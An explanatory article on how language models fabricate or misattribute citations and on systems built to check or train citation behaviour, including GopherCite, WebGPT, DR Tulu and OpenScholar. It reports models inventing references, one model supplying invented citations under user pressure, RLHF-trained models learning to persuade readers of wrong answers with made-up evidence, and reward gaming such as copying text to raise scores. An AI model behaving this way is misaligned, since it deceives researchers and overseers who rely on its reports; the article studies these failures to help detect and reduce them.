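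Conferences and publishers have mostly issued warnings and disclosure rules. The chairs of ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, warned authors about AI-generated content, including fabricated citations. The publisher IEEE requires authors to disclose their use of AI, but disclosure does not identify fabricated references. Topaz and colleagues want publishers to run an automated check before peer review, and 66 of the 94 people in the *GhostCite* survey strongly support one.

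### Checking that a reference exists

Ordinary software can do most of this check:

1. Look up the identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent number for a publication), and see whether it leads to a record.
2. Compare the title, authors and year in the record with those in the reference.
3. If there is no identifier, or the details don't match, search several databases for the title and pass anything still missing to a person.
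4. Build the bibliography entry from the database record, so that no model writes it.

Checking that a citation's identifier exists isn't enough to catch fabrication, as Jha and colleagues found when they tested Paper Pilot, their system for tracking claims in a manuscript. Each task gave a model four real papers and asked for a related-work section on six subtopics, with at least one citation for each. None of the papers covered the last two subtopics, so the model had to state the gap, leave it uncited or look elsewhere. In 15 drafts written without Paper Pilot's rules, GPT-5.2 produced 135 distinct citations, 34 of them fabricated. Only seven of the 34 had identifiers that didn't exist. The other 27 had real identifiers with the wrong authors or years, such as a "Kwiatkowska et al., 2011" whose identifier belongs to an unrelated bioinformatics paper. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and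 Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025) reports a similar pattern in GPT-4o, an older model. Of the 33 DOIs it gave for fabricated citations, 21 led to real but unrelated articles.

Matching titles requires some tolerance, because real references contain typing errors. *GhostCite*'s software scores the similarity of two titles from 0 to 1 and flags scores of 0.9 or lower. Only 0.4% of references in real papers scored that low, compared with about half of the references that models generated on request.

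People are still needed for the third step. Of the 2,530 references that *GhostCite*'s software flagged, 1,301 were found to be valid after a longer search, 490 were websites or other non-academic sources, and the remaining 739 were invalid. Sorting the flagged references took 16 research assistants about a month.

Chatbots from 2025 were poor at telling valid references from invalid ones. Thirteen models judged 100 references, half of them valid, and averaged 38% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing, though their search tools may not have been fully active. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports a similar weakness in commercial models such as GPT-5.2, which caught many forgeries but also rejected nearly half of the genuine references. The same article describes CiteAudit, a tool that combines AI agents with database and web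 searches and reaches 97.2% accuracy, so the problem seems to be relying on the model's own judgement.

Paper Pilot's rules prevent much of the problem earlier, by telling the model to cite only the supplied papers and mark any gap with a placeholder. Under these rules, GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini fabricated none of their 168 citations and marked 88 of 90 gaps. But when the user replied that the editor wouldn't accept placeholders, GPT-4o-mini supplied an invented or unapproved citation for 26 of 36 gaps, and GPT-5.2 did so for 2 of 24.

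Building entries from database records removes that weakness, because the model can only choose a record, not write one. Jha and colleagues did this for the 13 arXiv papers in their own bibliography. However, any errors in the database carry over into the entries. *GhostCite* found 16 papers that cite a well-known machine-learning method, AugMix, under the wrong title, and traced the error to the "cite" button on OpenReview, the site that hosted the original paper.

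### What the lookup misses

Fabricated references are also getting into the sources people use to check citations. One security paper in the *GhostCite* audit cites an article on hardware tampering that several other papers also cite. Google Scholar has an entry for the article, but the journal didn't publish it, and its volume and page numbers don't fit that year's issues. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have multiplied since 2024. Their own audit accepts a title that several papers have cited, so a fabricated reference would pass if enough papers repeated it. A stricter check would require the publisher's record or the document itself.

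The lookup also doesn't detect missing citations. In the Paper Pilot test without rules, GPT-4o-mini fabricated no references, but it covered all 60 unsupported subtopics in confident prose without citing a source. A real paper may also not support the claim it is cited for, or have little to do with it. For example, the opioid letter would pass all four steps.

Editors have to read the text around a citation to judge its relevance, and *CitePrism* (Mahesh, Gowda and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype to help them do that. The prototype extracts the citing sentence and those around it, checks the reference against databases, and flags missing identifiers, mismatched details and retractions. It then scores each reference's relevance out of 100. A language model's assessment of the context makes up 60% of the score, and the similarity between the abstracts of the citing and cited papers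 makes up the rest. Editors see the model's rationale beside the score, which they can overrule.

Mahesh and colleagues tested CitePrism on one manuscript, a pavement-engineering paper with 104 references that human annotators had labelled relevant or not. Agreement between the system and the annotators was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the cut-off at 17 points, the system flagged every reference that the annotators considered irrelevant, along with some relevant ones that an editor would have to clear by hand. They present this as a feasibility test. With only one manuscript, they couldn't tell whether the same cut-off would work for another paper, or whether the scores would help editors make better decisions.

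## GopherCite: training a model to quote its evidence

Database lookups and relevance scores catch a bad citation after it is written. Developers can also act earlier by training a model on people's judgements of its citations. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind did this with GopherCite, which they describe in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. They trained Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, to answer each question with a claim and a word-for-word quote from a web page.

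### A claim, a title and a quote

GopherCite writes its claim, the source's title and the quote as a single string, with symbols marking where each part starts. When asked about the dog in *Scooby-Doo*, it answers "A Great Dane dog" and quotes a sentence from Wikipedia that mentions "their talking Great Dane named Scooby-Doo". As the model writes the quote, software blocks any word that doesn't match the retrieved page, so the model can't invent a quote but can still choose a poor one.

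GopherCite sends the user's question to Google unchanged, and the model writes many candidate answers, each based on one of the top results. A reward model scores the candidates, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Most of the training effort went into teaching the model to write good candidates and the reward model to recognise them.

### What the raters judged

Paid raters saw a question with two candidate answers, each with its quote, and judged whether each answer was plausible and supported. An answer is "plausible" if it would be a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation. It is "supported" if the quote alone is enough to convince the rater that the whole answer is true. Raters who knew that an answer was false had to mark it as unsupported, which makes this test stricter than AIS, where the truth of the claim doesn't matter. Finally, the raters chose the answer they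 preferred or declared a tie.

An answer can be supported by its quote without being plausible, and vice versa. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit with seeds there, and quoted a page saying so. The raters marked this answer as supported but not plausible, since it doesn't explain why. When asked for a town in West Yorkshire on the River Aire with a rugby league team, GopherCite named Castleford and quoted a sentence about the team. The raters marked this answer as plausible but not supported, presumably because the quote mentions neither the county nor the river.

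Menick and colleagues first tested the raters and kept those whose preferences matched the researchers' on at least 85% of trial examples. GopherCite was therefore trained largely on the research team's preferences, which the raters applied to a large number of examples.

Training ran in a loop:

1. Raters judge answers from the best model so far. In the first round this was plain Gopher with a few examples in its prompt, and the raters' choices left about 5,000 good answers.
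2. The team fine-tunes Gopher on the answers that raters marked as both plausible and supported.
3. The team trains a reward model on the raters' choices between pairs of answers, of which it eventually had 33,242.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the fine-tuned model so that it writes high-scoring answers more often.

The team went through this loop four times with short factual questions and twice more with questions that need an explanation.

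### From a preference to a number

The reward model reads a question, an answer and its quote, and returns one number, *r*. It doesn't see the rest of the page, because the raters didn't either. The difference between two scores predicts which answer a rater will prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

If the rater does prefer A, the loss for that comparison is

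L = −ln σ(*r*_A − *r*_B)

Training changes the reward model to make this loss smaller, averaged over all the comparisons.

Suppose a rater compares two answers to the question of how often patients become addicted to opioids. Answer A says that there were four documented cases among 11,882 hospital patients who received narcotics, and quotes that count from the 1980 letter. Answer B says that addiction is rare in patients with chronic pain, and quotes the letter's title. Suppose also that the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of raters would prefer A. If the rater chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and the correction to the scores is nearly three times as strong. If the rater calls a tie, the target is 50%, and the loss is lowest when the two scores are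 equal.

This formula doesn't measure whether A is correct. If most raters chose B because it sounds more useful, the reward model would learn to score answers like B higher. GopherCite has a partial safeguard, because its reward model also learns to predict whether raters marked an answer as both supported and plausible, and the two losses are weighted equally.

### Choosing answers or changing the model

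There are two ways to use the finished reward model. Reranking leaves the writing model alone, has it produce perhaps 64 answers, and keeps the best one. Gao and colleagues later did the same with an automatic citation score. Reinforcement learning changes the writing model itself, to maximise

J(π) = E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here *x* is the question with its retrieved text, *y* is an answer, π is the model in training and π₀ is the fine-tuned model it started from. The first term is the average reward. The KL term measures how far the model has moved from π₀ by averaging ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) over the answers it now writes. A larger β keeps the model closer to π₀. Menick and colleagues give the penalty a weight of α and the rest of the loss a weight of 1 − α, so β corresponds to α/(1 − α).

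The penalty is there because the reward is only an estimate. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the reward as at best a proxy for the real goal, one that a model can over-optimise. Without a penalty, GopherCite might also have kept repeating one high-scoring kind of answer.

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made answer A 20 times as likely as it was at the start. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is 0.3 and A's reward falls from 1.5 to 1.2. Answer B would lose the same amount if it also became 20 times as likely. The penalty slows every shift away from the starting model, including shifts towards answers that only look good.

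### Results on two sets of questions

The team tested GopherCite on 115 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with short factual answers, and 121 from ELI5, a set from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The table shows the share of answers that most raters judged both supported and plausible.

| Method | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
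| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuned model, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with reranking (best of 64 and best of 16) | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Human answer with a human-chosen passage | 83.5% | no such answers |

Reranking helped more than reinforcement learning. Combining them gave the best result on ELI5 but not on Natural Questions. The margins of error were six or seven points, so the differences between the two reranked models may be due to chance. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made the answers less varied, which left reranking with fewer distinct answers to choose from. They also trained the model more on ELI5 questions during reinforcement learning.

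The team kept only ELI5 questions whose top Reddit answer contained a link. Somebody had already found a source for these questions, so they were probably easier to support than those in the full set. Raters preferred GopherCite's answers to those Reddit answers 42.9% of the time, often because of how an answer was structured.

GopherCite can also decline to answer, replying "I don't know" if even the best candidate's reward model score is below a threshold. With the threshold set so that it attempted 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its answers on Natural Questions and more than 80% on ELI5 were supported and plausible. The reward model's scores were a better basis for choosing which questions to skip than the writing model's own probabilities.

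Out of 100 factual questions, the system gives about 80 good answers and 20 bad ones when it answers everything, and about 63 good and 7 bad when it can decline to answer. Declining therefore loses 17 good answers and avoids 13 bad ones. On ELI5, it loses 11 good answers and avoids 19 bad ones, so the tradeoff is better on the harder questions. A researcher who would otherwise have to check every answer might accept either tradeoff.

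### WebGPT and the comparison of whole answers

A few months before GopherCite, OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) used similar training on a model that did its own browsing. The model, a version of GPT-3, sent queries to Bing, followed links, scrolled, and saved extracts from pages, then wrote a paragraph-length answer with those extracts as references. It learned to browse from about 6,000 human demonstrations, and people also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers.

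WebGPT's raters compared whole answers, each with its collected references. They could annotate an answer in more detail, but training used only the final verdict of better, worse or equally good. An answer with one unsupported sentence could win on its other merits, and the reward model would get no signal about which sentence was unsupported. GopherCite's raters checked one short claim against one quote, so their verdict on support was easier to interpret.

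Raters preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to those of its human demonstrators 56% of the time and to the top Reddit answers 69% of the time, with WebGPT's citations removed for the Reddit comparison to make it fairer. As with GopherCite, reranking improved answers more than reinforcement learning did, and combining the two added little. Raters preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. They preferred answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning to the same baseline 58% of the time.

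Both teams wanted references to help the raters. Checking whether a passage supports a claim takes a minute, whereas finding out whether the claim is true can take hours of research and some expertise. Raters also agree with each other more often when they judge support rather than truth. Even so, Nakano and colleagues found that raters struggled to spot subtle fabrications.

### Raters reward what looks supported

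A model trained on raters' approval learns to produce what they approve of, which may include support that only looks sound. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure encourages a model to pick references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which tended to accept the assumptions in a question. When asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

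Menick and colleagues list similar limits. A quote can be selective, as when it comes from a study that other researchers failed to replicate. The source can be wrong, since GopherCite treats whatever Google returns as reliable. Some true claims also have no quotable source. To support "No US President was ever an AI researcher", a system would need the occupation of every president.

The researchers gave GopherCite the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, to measure the gap between support and truth. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers supported and plausible, but only 22.2% true and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The raters' comments suggest that they knew such answers weren't literally true but still marked them supported and plausible, so the fault lay partly in the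 rating instructions.

Neither team measured whether training had made wrong answers harder to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using Llama-2-7B, a much smaller model. Given a long passage and a question about it, the model chose one of two answers and argued for its choice. The team gave 35 experienced readers the passage and three minutes to judge whether the model was right. The readers earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after preference training.

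After training, the readers approved more of the model's answers, but those answers were hardly more likely to be correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that readers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% when the reward model was trained on judgements of the same task. The share rose from 46.7% to 70.2% when the reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two chatbots' answers. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, so they weren't simply paying less attention.

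After training, the model was better at arguing for wrong answers. It had invented evidence before training too, but some of that evidence was nonsensical or irrelevant, and its later inventions were more convincing. It once made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and a reader agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". It also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to favour the wrong choice.

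GopherCite's constraint on quotes would have blocked the invented statistics, but it doesn't stop real fragments from being taken out of context. Its raters were less able to notice this than Wen and colleagues' readers, who had the full passage. But a short quote is much easier to assess in one minute than a passage of several thousand words is in three, and GopherCite's raters had to judge support separately from preference. Wen and colleagues also tested only small models, with strict time limits and yes-or-no verdicts. Their experiment doesn't show that GopherCite misled anyone, but it makes the 80% harder to interpret, because that figure comes from people answering the same two questions used to train the system.

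### Rewarding words that a program can find

DeepMind and OpenAI both suggested addressing this objection with a second model that looks for evidence against the first one's claim, but neither tested the idea in these papers. Another reply is to remove the human raters. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) replaced human judgement with a word-matching program. Their method, Quote-Tuning, trains a model to repeat, without any search, Wikipedia text it memorised during its original training.

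The program splits an answer into overlapping runs of 25 characters and calculates what share of them appear in Wikipedia. The model writes several answers to each question, and the program pairs a high-share answer with a lower-share answer of similar length. The model then learns to prefer the higher-share answer. The loss has the same form as GopherCite's, with each score *r* replaced by β ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)), so there is no separate reward model to train.

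For Llama-2-7B-Chat on Natural Questions, the average share rose from 34.9% to 54.5%. On ELI5 questions, which weren't used in training, it rose from 26.8% to 41.4%. When asked who had won the most MVP awards in American professional basketball, the original model named LeBron James with four, then listed Bill Russell with five. After training, it correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar with six, and 60.6% of the answer matched Wikipedia.

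Confident prose doesn't affect the results of such a program, but matching words are weaker evidence than they look, because the program checks only that they occur somewhere in Wikipedia. It ignores which article they come from and whom they describe. If the model had attached "has won the award a record six times" to the wrong player, most of the sentence would still have matched.

### Rubrics and citation scores as rewards

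More recent systems use a model to grade answers against a checklist. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an open deep-research agent with eight billion parameters, the one that kept most of its citations when asked to reformat its reports. Another model searches the web for each training question and writes a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a good answer should meet. A judge model scores the answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and the weighted total is the reward.

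At each training step, a model compares several of the agent's answers to the same question and adds rubric criteria that separate the better answers from the worse. It can also add penalties for tricks it detects. One example in the paper is copying retrieved text word for word to raise citation precision, which is close to what Quote-Tuning rewards. The system drops any added criterion on which all the answers score the same.

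DR Tulu also has a separate reward for citations:

*R* = 0.6 × F + 0.4 × V

V is the share of citations that point to a passage the agent actually retrieved. F is the average score over claims. A cited claim's score is the harmonic mean of the judge's ratings for support (1, 0.5 or 0) and relevance (1 or 0). An uncited claim scores 1 if the judge thinks it needs no citation.

Suppose an answer makes only the claim that opioids rarely addict patients with chronic pain, and cites the 1980 letter. A judge might well call this partly supported and relevant, which gives a harmonic mean of 0.67. The passage is real, so V is 1 and the reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 1, or 0.80. A real citation that supports nothing would still get a reward of 0.40. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses the same weights, and its instructions to the judge are also lenient. They say to rate a statement as fully supported if the passage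 supports most of it, whereas ALCE would score that statement 0.

Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's citation precision from 65.3% to 90.5% on a benchmark of scientific questions, and its recall from 51.6% to 71.6%. It is unclear how much of this came from the citation reward. Shao and colleagues split one training run in two after 650 steps and switched the citation reward off in one branch. By step 1,300, the branch without the reward averaged 61.2 across four benchmarks, and the branch with it averaged 60.6. The agent may have learned all it could from the citation reward in the first 650 steps, or the rubrics may have been enough by themselves.

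Training that ignores citations doesn't seem to improve them. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) examined agents trained only to reach correct answers, and measured how often they cited a passage that hadn't produced the sentence. The rate for one agent, Search-R1, differed from its base model's by −1.2 to +4.3 percentage points on four datasets, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The agents' training didn't penalize them for citing the wrong passage. GopherCite has a related gap, since its training rewards a quote that agrees with the answer, whether or not the model relied on it.

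Other developers in 2026 have made the citation part of the reward more demanding. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) breaks a difficult question into single steps and rewards an agent for citing correct evidence at each step and linking the steps to its final answer. Agents trained this way did better and took fewer shortcuts than agents rewarded for the answer alone. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) trains agents to write peer reviews and rebuttals. It penalises any text with more than 3.5 citations per source, because an agent could otherwise raise its score by repeating citations.

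### Where human judgement still comes in

People who once compared answers now mostly write the judge's instructions, and one careless line can affect thousands of verdicts. When Shao and colleagues tested DR Tulu on genetic diseases, they used a model judge to decide whether sources supported the agents' claims. When only a source's title was available, the instructions were to accept the claim if the title suggested that the paper was likely relevant. Under that rule, the opioid letter's title alone would be enough for the judge to accept the claim about chronic pain.

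People also provide the tests that show whether a reward has worked. The four benchmarks for DR Tulu use rubrics that people wrote or verified, and the genetics test uses facts that two specialists agreed on for each of 24 gene variants. These tests are needed because the training runs with the highest reward didn't always score best on the benchmarks. Shao and colleagues suspect that a model can learn to earn high scores from the particular judge used in training.

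Published papers contain millions of human decisions about what to cite, and *ATTRICITE* (2026) uses some of them as training data. A small model reads a passage with its citation removed, searches for papers, and earns a reward only if it picks the one the authors cited. It can choose only from papers it has found in Semantic Scholar, a large index, and this restriction should keep out most fabricated references. But the model also learns the authors' mistakes. If it were trained on the papers whose authors misread the opioid letter, it would be rewarded for citing the letter as they did.

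Slower human judgement may be worth the extra time. Wen and colleagues also trained a model on the correct answers to their reading questions, which three to five people had settled without a time limit. When that model was wrong, it misled readers far less often than the models trained on predicted human approval. Untimed panels are too expensive for most training data, and they still apply one standard to everybody. A researcher can only tell the system while using it whether "in the short term" fairly describes six weeks in a particular review.

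## OpenScholar: answering from retrieved passages

GopherCite supported one short claim with one quote from a web page. A literature review makes many claims from many papers, and the people who rate it have to know the field. OpenScholar, a research assistant from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), leaves most of the rating to a language model. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) described it in the preprint *OpenScholar*, and *Nature* published the final version in February 2026. The team released the model, the code and the collection of papers, so outsiders can follow how it handles citations from start to finish.

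### One question through the pipeline

OpenScholar draws on a store of 45 million open-access papers. It splits each paper into 250-word passages, about 234 million in total, and puts the paper's title in front of each passage. A small model called a retriever turns each passage into a vector (a list of numbers), so that passages on similar subjects have similar vectors.

Suppose a researcher asks how often patients with chronic pain become addicted to prescription opioids. The system works through six steps:

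1. It runs three searches. The retriever finds the 100 passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. The language model writes keywords for Semantic Scholar, and the system takes the most cited papers that match. A web search of academic sites adds up to ten more results.
2. A second model, the reranker, reads the question together with each candidate passage and scores its relevance. The system adjusts the scores for citation counts, allows at most three passages per paper and keeps the best ten.
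3. The language model drafts an answer from those passages, with numbered markers that point to them.
4. The same model writes up to three sentences of feedback on its draft. Here it might write "Add results for patients who take opioids at home for months or years." If content is missing, it also writes a search query, and the system fetches more passages.
5. The model revises the answer once for each sentence of feedback.
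6. The model checks that passages support the claims that need a citation, and adds citations where they are missing.

Asai and colleagues write the core of this process as

*y*, *C* = *G*(*x*, *R*(*x*, *D*))

Here *x* is the question, *D* is the store of papers, and *R* is the search and reranking, so *R*(*x*, *D*) is the set of passages given to the language model *G*. *G* produces the answer *y* and the list of citations *C*. Every citation in *C* has to point to one of the passages, so *G* cannot cite an invented paper. However, *y* can still include statements that come from *G*'s training and not from any of the passages. The formula covers a single draft. For each revision, *G* also receives the previous answer, the feedback and any new passages.

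The 1980 opioid letter would probably reach the model, because both the Semantic Scholar search and the reranker favour highly cited papers. Its five sentences would fit in one passage, so the model would at least receive the word "hospitalized". A longer paper may describe its patients in one passage and its results in another, and the model may receive only the results.

### Training examples without human raters

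The team tested the pipeline with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and also trained its own small version of Llama, with eight billion parameters. This model learned mainly from a larger model's work, whereas GopherCite had learned from thousands of human choices between answers. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters wrote questions based on 10,000 paper abstracts and answered them with the pipeline. The team used its drafts, feedback and revisions as training examples, mixed with existing training data.

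The larger model also selected which examples to keep. It compared each first draft with the final answer and chose the first draft about 20% of the time, because revision had over-edited the text or made it repetitive. It then rated the chosen version, and the team discarded any answer that scored below 4.5 out of 5 for either organisation or factual precision and citation accuracy. Human experts wrote the test questions and judged the finished system.

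### Correctness and invented references

The team built a benchmark, ScholarQABench. The *Nature* version has about 3,000 questions and 250 long expert answers, according to the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026). In the preprint, 2,759 of the 2,967 questions have no reference answer and are used only to test citations. Another 100, all in computer science, each come with a rubric listing the points a good answer should include, 4.4 on average. For the other 108, doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers wrote cited answers without help from a language model, spending an average of 56 minutes on each.

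On the computer science rubrics, OpenScholar's small model scored 51.1 out of 100, against 45.0 for GPT-4o without retrieval and 45.6 for PaperQA2, a literature agent built on GPT-4o. Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026) gives these leads as 6.1% and 5.5%, but they are points, not percentages. General qualities, including length, citations and excerpts, make up 40% of the score, so a system that answers from memory is at a disadvantage. The team could give PaperQA2 only open-access papers, which may also have lowered its score.

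The study's best-known figure is that GPT-4o fabricated 78–90% of its citations. The preprint's detailed counts are slightly different, at 78.7% in computer science and 94.8% in biomedicine. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they come from a May 2024 model that had no search tool and had to list papers from memory. In the test described earlier, models with web search invented 3–13% of the web addresses they cited. OpenScholar's small model invented no papers in either field, as expected, because it can cite only what it has retrieved.

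### What it means to cite as well as an expert

Asai and colleagues tested whether the citations supported the claims by using a small model to apply the ALCE rules to each sentence. The table gives the results for the 108 questions with expert answers, and the share of comparisons in which scientists preferred the system's answer to the expert's.

| Who wrote the answer | Citations per answer | Citation precision | Citation recall | Preferred to the expert's answer |
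|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6.0 | 44.4% | 41.5% | – |
| OpenScholar, small model | 21.6 | 42.5% | 43.2% | 51% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 9.8 | 38.0% | 37.1% | 70% |
| PaperQA2 | 3.1 | 53.1% | 42.2% | not compared |
| GPT-4o without retrieval | 3.8 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 32% |

OpenScholar's small model matches the experts on this automatic test, but more than half of the experts' citations fail it. That can't be a fair measure of their scholarship, because they had to copy out a supporting paragraph for every citation, and human readers find errors of content in only about one in six quotations in medical papers. Asai and colleagues suggest that the test is too strict, because a citation in a neighbouring sentence often supports a sentence that has none. The judge presumably makes mistakes as well. The scores therefore don't show how often a reader would find the claim in the cited passage.

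### What the 16 scientists preferred

Sixteen scientists compared the answers. Twelve of them had also written answers for the benchmark, but nobody judged answers to their own questions. The scientists much preferred the GPT-4o version of OpenScholar to the small model, although that version's citations scored lower on both measures.

The scientists can't have checked many of the citations, because an evaluation took about five minutes and the small model's answers had nearly 22 citations each. Of the 59 written explanations analysed, 29% mentioned coverage and 9% mentioned citations. A photonics specialist who compared two answers about cooling levitated nanoparticles chose OpenScholar's because it had more detail, but complained that it cited theoretical papers when introducing experimental techniques. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the scientists may have paid more attention to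 the writing than to the facts or the citations.

Length alone doesn't explain the scientists' preference for OpenScholar's answers. In the *Nature* version, the two OpenScholar systems wrote an average of 1,447 and 706 words and the experts 424, as Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) reports. To test the effect of length, the team had GPT-4o shorten its answers to 50 of the questions to about 333 words. The scientists judged the short versions at least as good as the experts' answers for 75% of the questions, compared with 77% for the full-length answers.

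### Removing one part at a time

The team also removed parts of the system one at a time and repeated the computer science test. Citation F1 is the harmonic mean of citation precision and recall.

| Version | Small model: correctness | Small model: citation F1 | GPT-4o: correctness | GPT-4o: citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 51.3 | 47.9 | 57.7 | 39.5 |
| No reranking | 49.6 | 28.2 | 52.4 | 22.9 |
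| No feedback | 51.1 | 50.2 | 55.1 | 31.0 |
| No final citation check | 49.3 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 30.6 |
| No special training | 49.4 | 42.3 | – | – |

Removing reranking lowers citation F1 by 20 points for the small model and 17 for GPT-4o, far more than removing any other component. Adding more passages does not make up for choosing them poorly. An ordinary eight-billion-parameter Llama's citation F1 fell to as little as 10 when it was given more passages, while OpenScholar's trained version stayed at around 40 with up to 20 passages.

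Criticising its own draft helped GPT-4o, whose citation F1 was 8.5 points lower without this feedback. There is no sign that feedback improved the small model's citations. That model scored 2.3 points higher without it, a difference that could easily be chance with only 100 questions.

### One model as writer, critic and checker

A single language model writes the draft, the feedback and the revisions, and then checks the citations. The model can detect that its answer omits a group of patients by comparing the draft with the question, but it is less likely to detect that it has misread a passage, because it may misread it again during the check.

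The experiments that removed parts of the system don't show how often the final check approves a misreading. The check raises the average score, but it could do that by adding missing citations while approving every misreading. The training examples have the same weakness, because the larger Llama rated the citation accuracy of its own answers, and the small model learned from any misreadings that got through. The benchmark uses a different model to score citations, and developers could also give the final check to an independent judge.

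OpenScholar adds a citation when a claim lacks one. *Attributable by Construction* includes a step that deletes a claim if no passage supports it, but Asai and colleagues don't describe such a step for OpenScholar. A model told to add a missing citation may cite the closest passage on the topic even if it doesn't support the claim. For the claim about chronic pain, that passage could be the opioid letter.

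### A supporting source may not be the one the model used

Late citations raise a further problem even when they are all correct. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish a correct citation, whose source supports the statement, from a faithful one. Suppose a system retrieves a set of documents *A* and cites document *a* for statement *s*. The citation is faithful if

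- *a* is in *A*,
- *a* supports *s*, and
- *a* had a causal effect on *s*, meaning that the model relied on it to produce the statement.

Citation recall and precision test only whether the cited passages support the text. Most language models can state from training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, so a model could write that sentence without using the retrieved documents and then cite one that agrees. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. The reader would see the same sentence and citation if the model had taken the fact from the document.

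They regard citations that a system adds after writing as unfaithful by design. OpenScholar only partly fits this description because it writes most citation markers along with the text. Even when it adds a citation at the end, the cited passage may have been in the model's input when it wrote the sentence. The preprint doesn't report how many citations the final check adds.

Citations written along with the text can be unfaithful too. Wallat and colleagues tested Cohere's Command R+, a model trained to give cited answers, on questions from Natural Questions. They took a fragment that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it without context to a different document, and asked the question again. When the new answer repeated the fragment, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was a random document, 57% if it was a relevant one that the model hadn't cited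 before, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

The experiment gives good evidence that Command R+ sometimes cites a document because the words match. It doesn't show that 57% of ordinary citations are unfaithful, because the altered documents were designed to elicit such citations. It also doesn't show where the answers came from, which would require examining the model's internals. Wallat and colleagues tested only this model and call their analysis limited.

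Researchers who open the passage and find the claim there can use the claim, however the model produced it. Human authors also write sentences from memory and look up the reference afterwards, and the AIS definition of support doesn't depend on where a statement came from.

Faithfulness matters more to people who rely on citations without checking them all. Ten correct citations are good evidence about the rest if the model takes its claims from the passages, but if it writes from memory, they may only show that support is easy to find for well-known facts. A model that starts with a claim and then looks for support can also find some when most studies contradict the claim. For example, many papers repeat the false claim that opioids rarely cause addiction. A model could absorb it in training and then cite one of those papers, and the review would be wrong even though the citation supports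 the sentence.

Faithful citations also matter when a journal retracts a paper, because a researcher will want to revisit the claims that came from it, and unfaithful citations don't identify them.

### Scholar QA: quotes before sentences

More than 30,000 people have used OpenScholar's demo, and Ai2 has built further systems on the work. *Ai2 Scholar QA* (Singh, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that became the report generator in Asta, a set of research tools Ai2 launched in August 2025. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) traces this development and names DR Tulu as another continuation.

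Scholar QA gathers its evidence before it writes. It retrieves up to 256 passages and 20 abstracts, and a reranker keeps the best 50. A language model reads these one paper at a time, copies word-for-word quotes that help answer the question, and discards papers that have none. It then plans the sections, assigns quotes to them, and writes each section from its quotes. Clicking a citation often shows the excerpts that the system used. Because the quotes are selected before the text is written, a sentence is more likely to come from the quote it cites, although the model can still draw on what it learned in training.

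The first version was supposed to write only from quotes. When the retrieved passages were poor, it discussed the quotes without answering the question. The rubrics for over 30% of the benchmark's computer science questions also required background that the question didn't mention. Singh and colleagues therefore let the model write from memory and told it to cite such text as "LLM Memory". This fits Wallat and colleagues' advice that a model answering from memory should cite itself or nothing. The label's reliability depends on how accurately the model identifies where each sentence came from.

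*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that a trustworthy synthesis should separate the observations reported in a source from its authors' hypotheses, independently reproduced results from those of a single laboratory, and all of these from the system's own conclusions. An ordinary citation marker does not show these distinctions.

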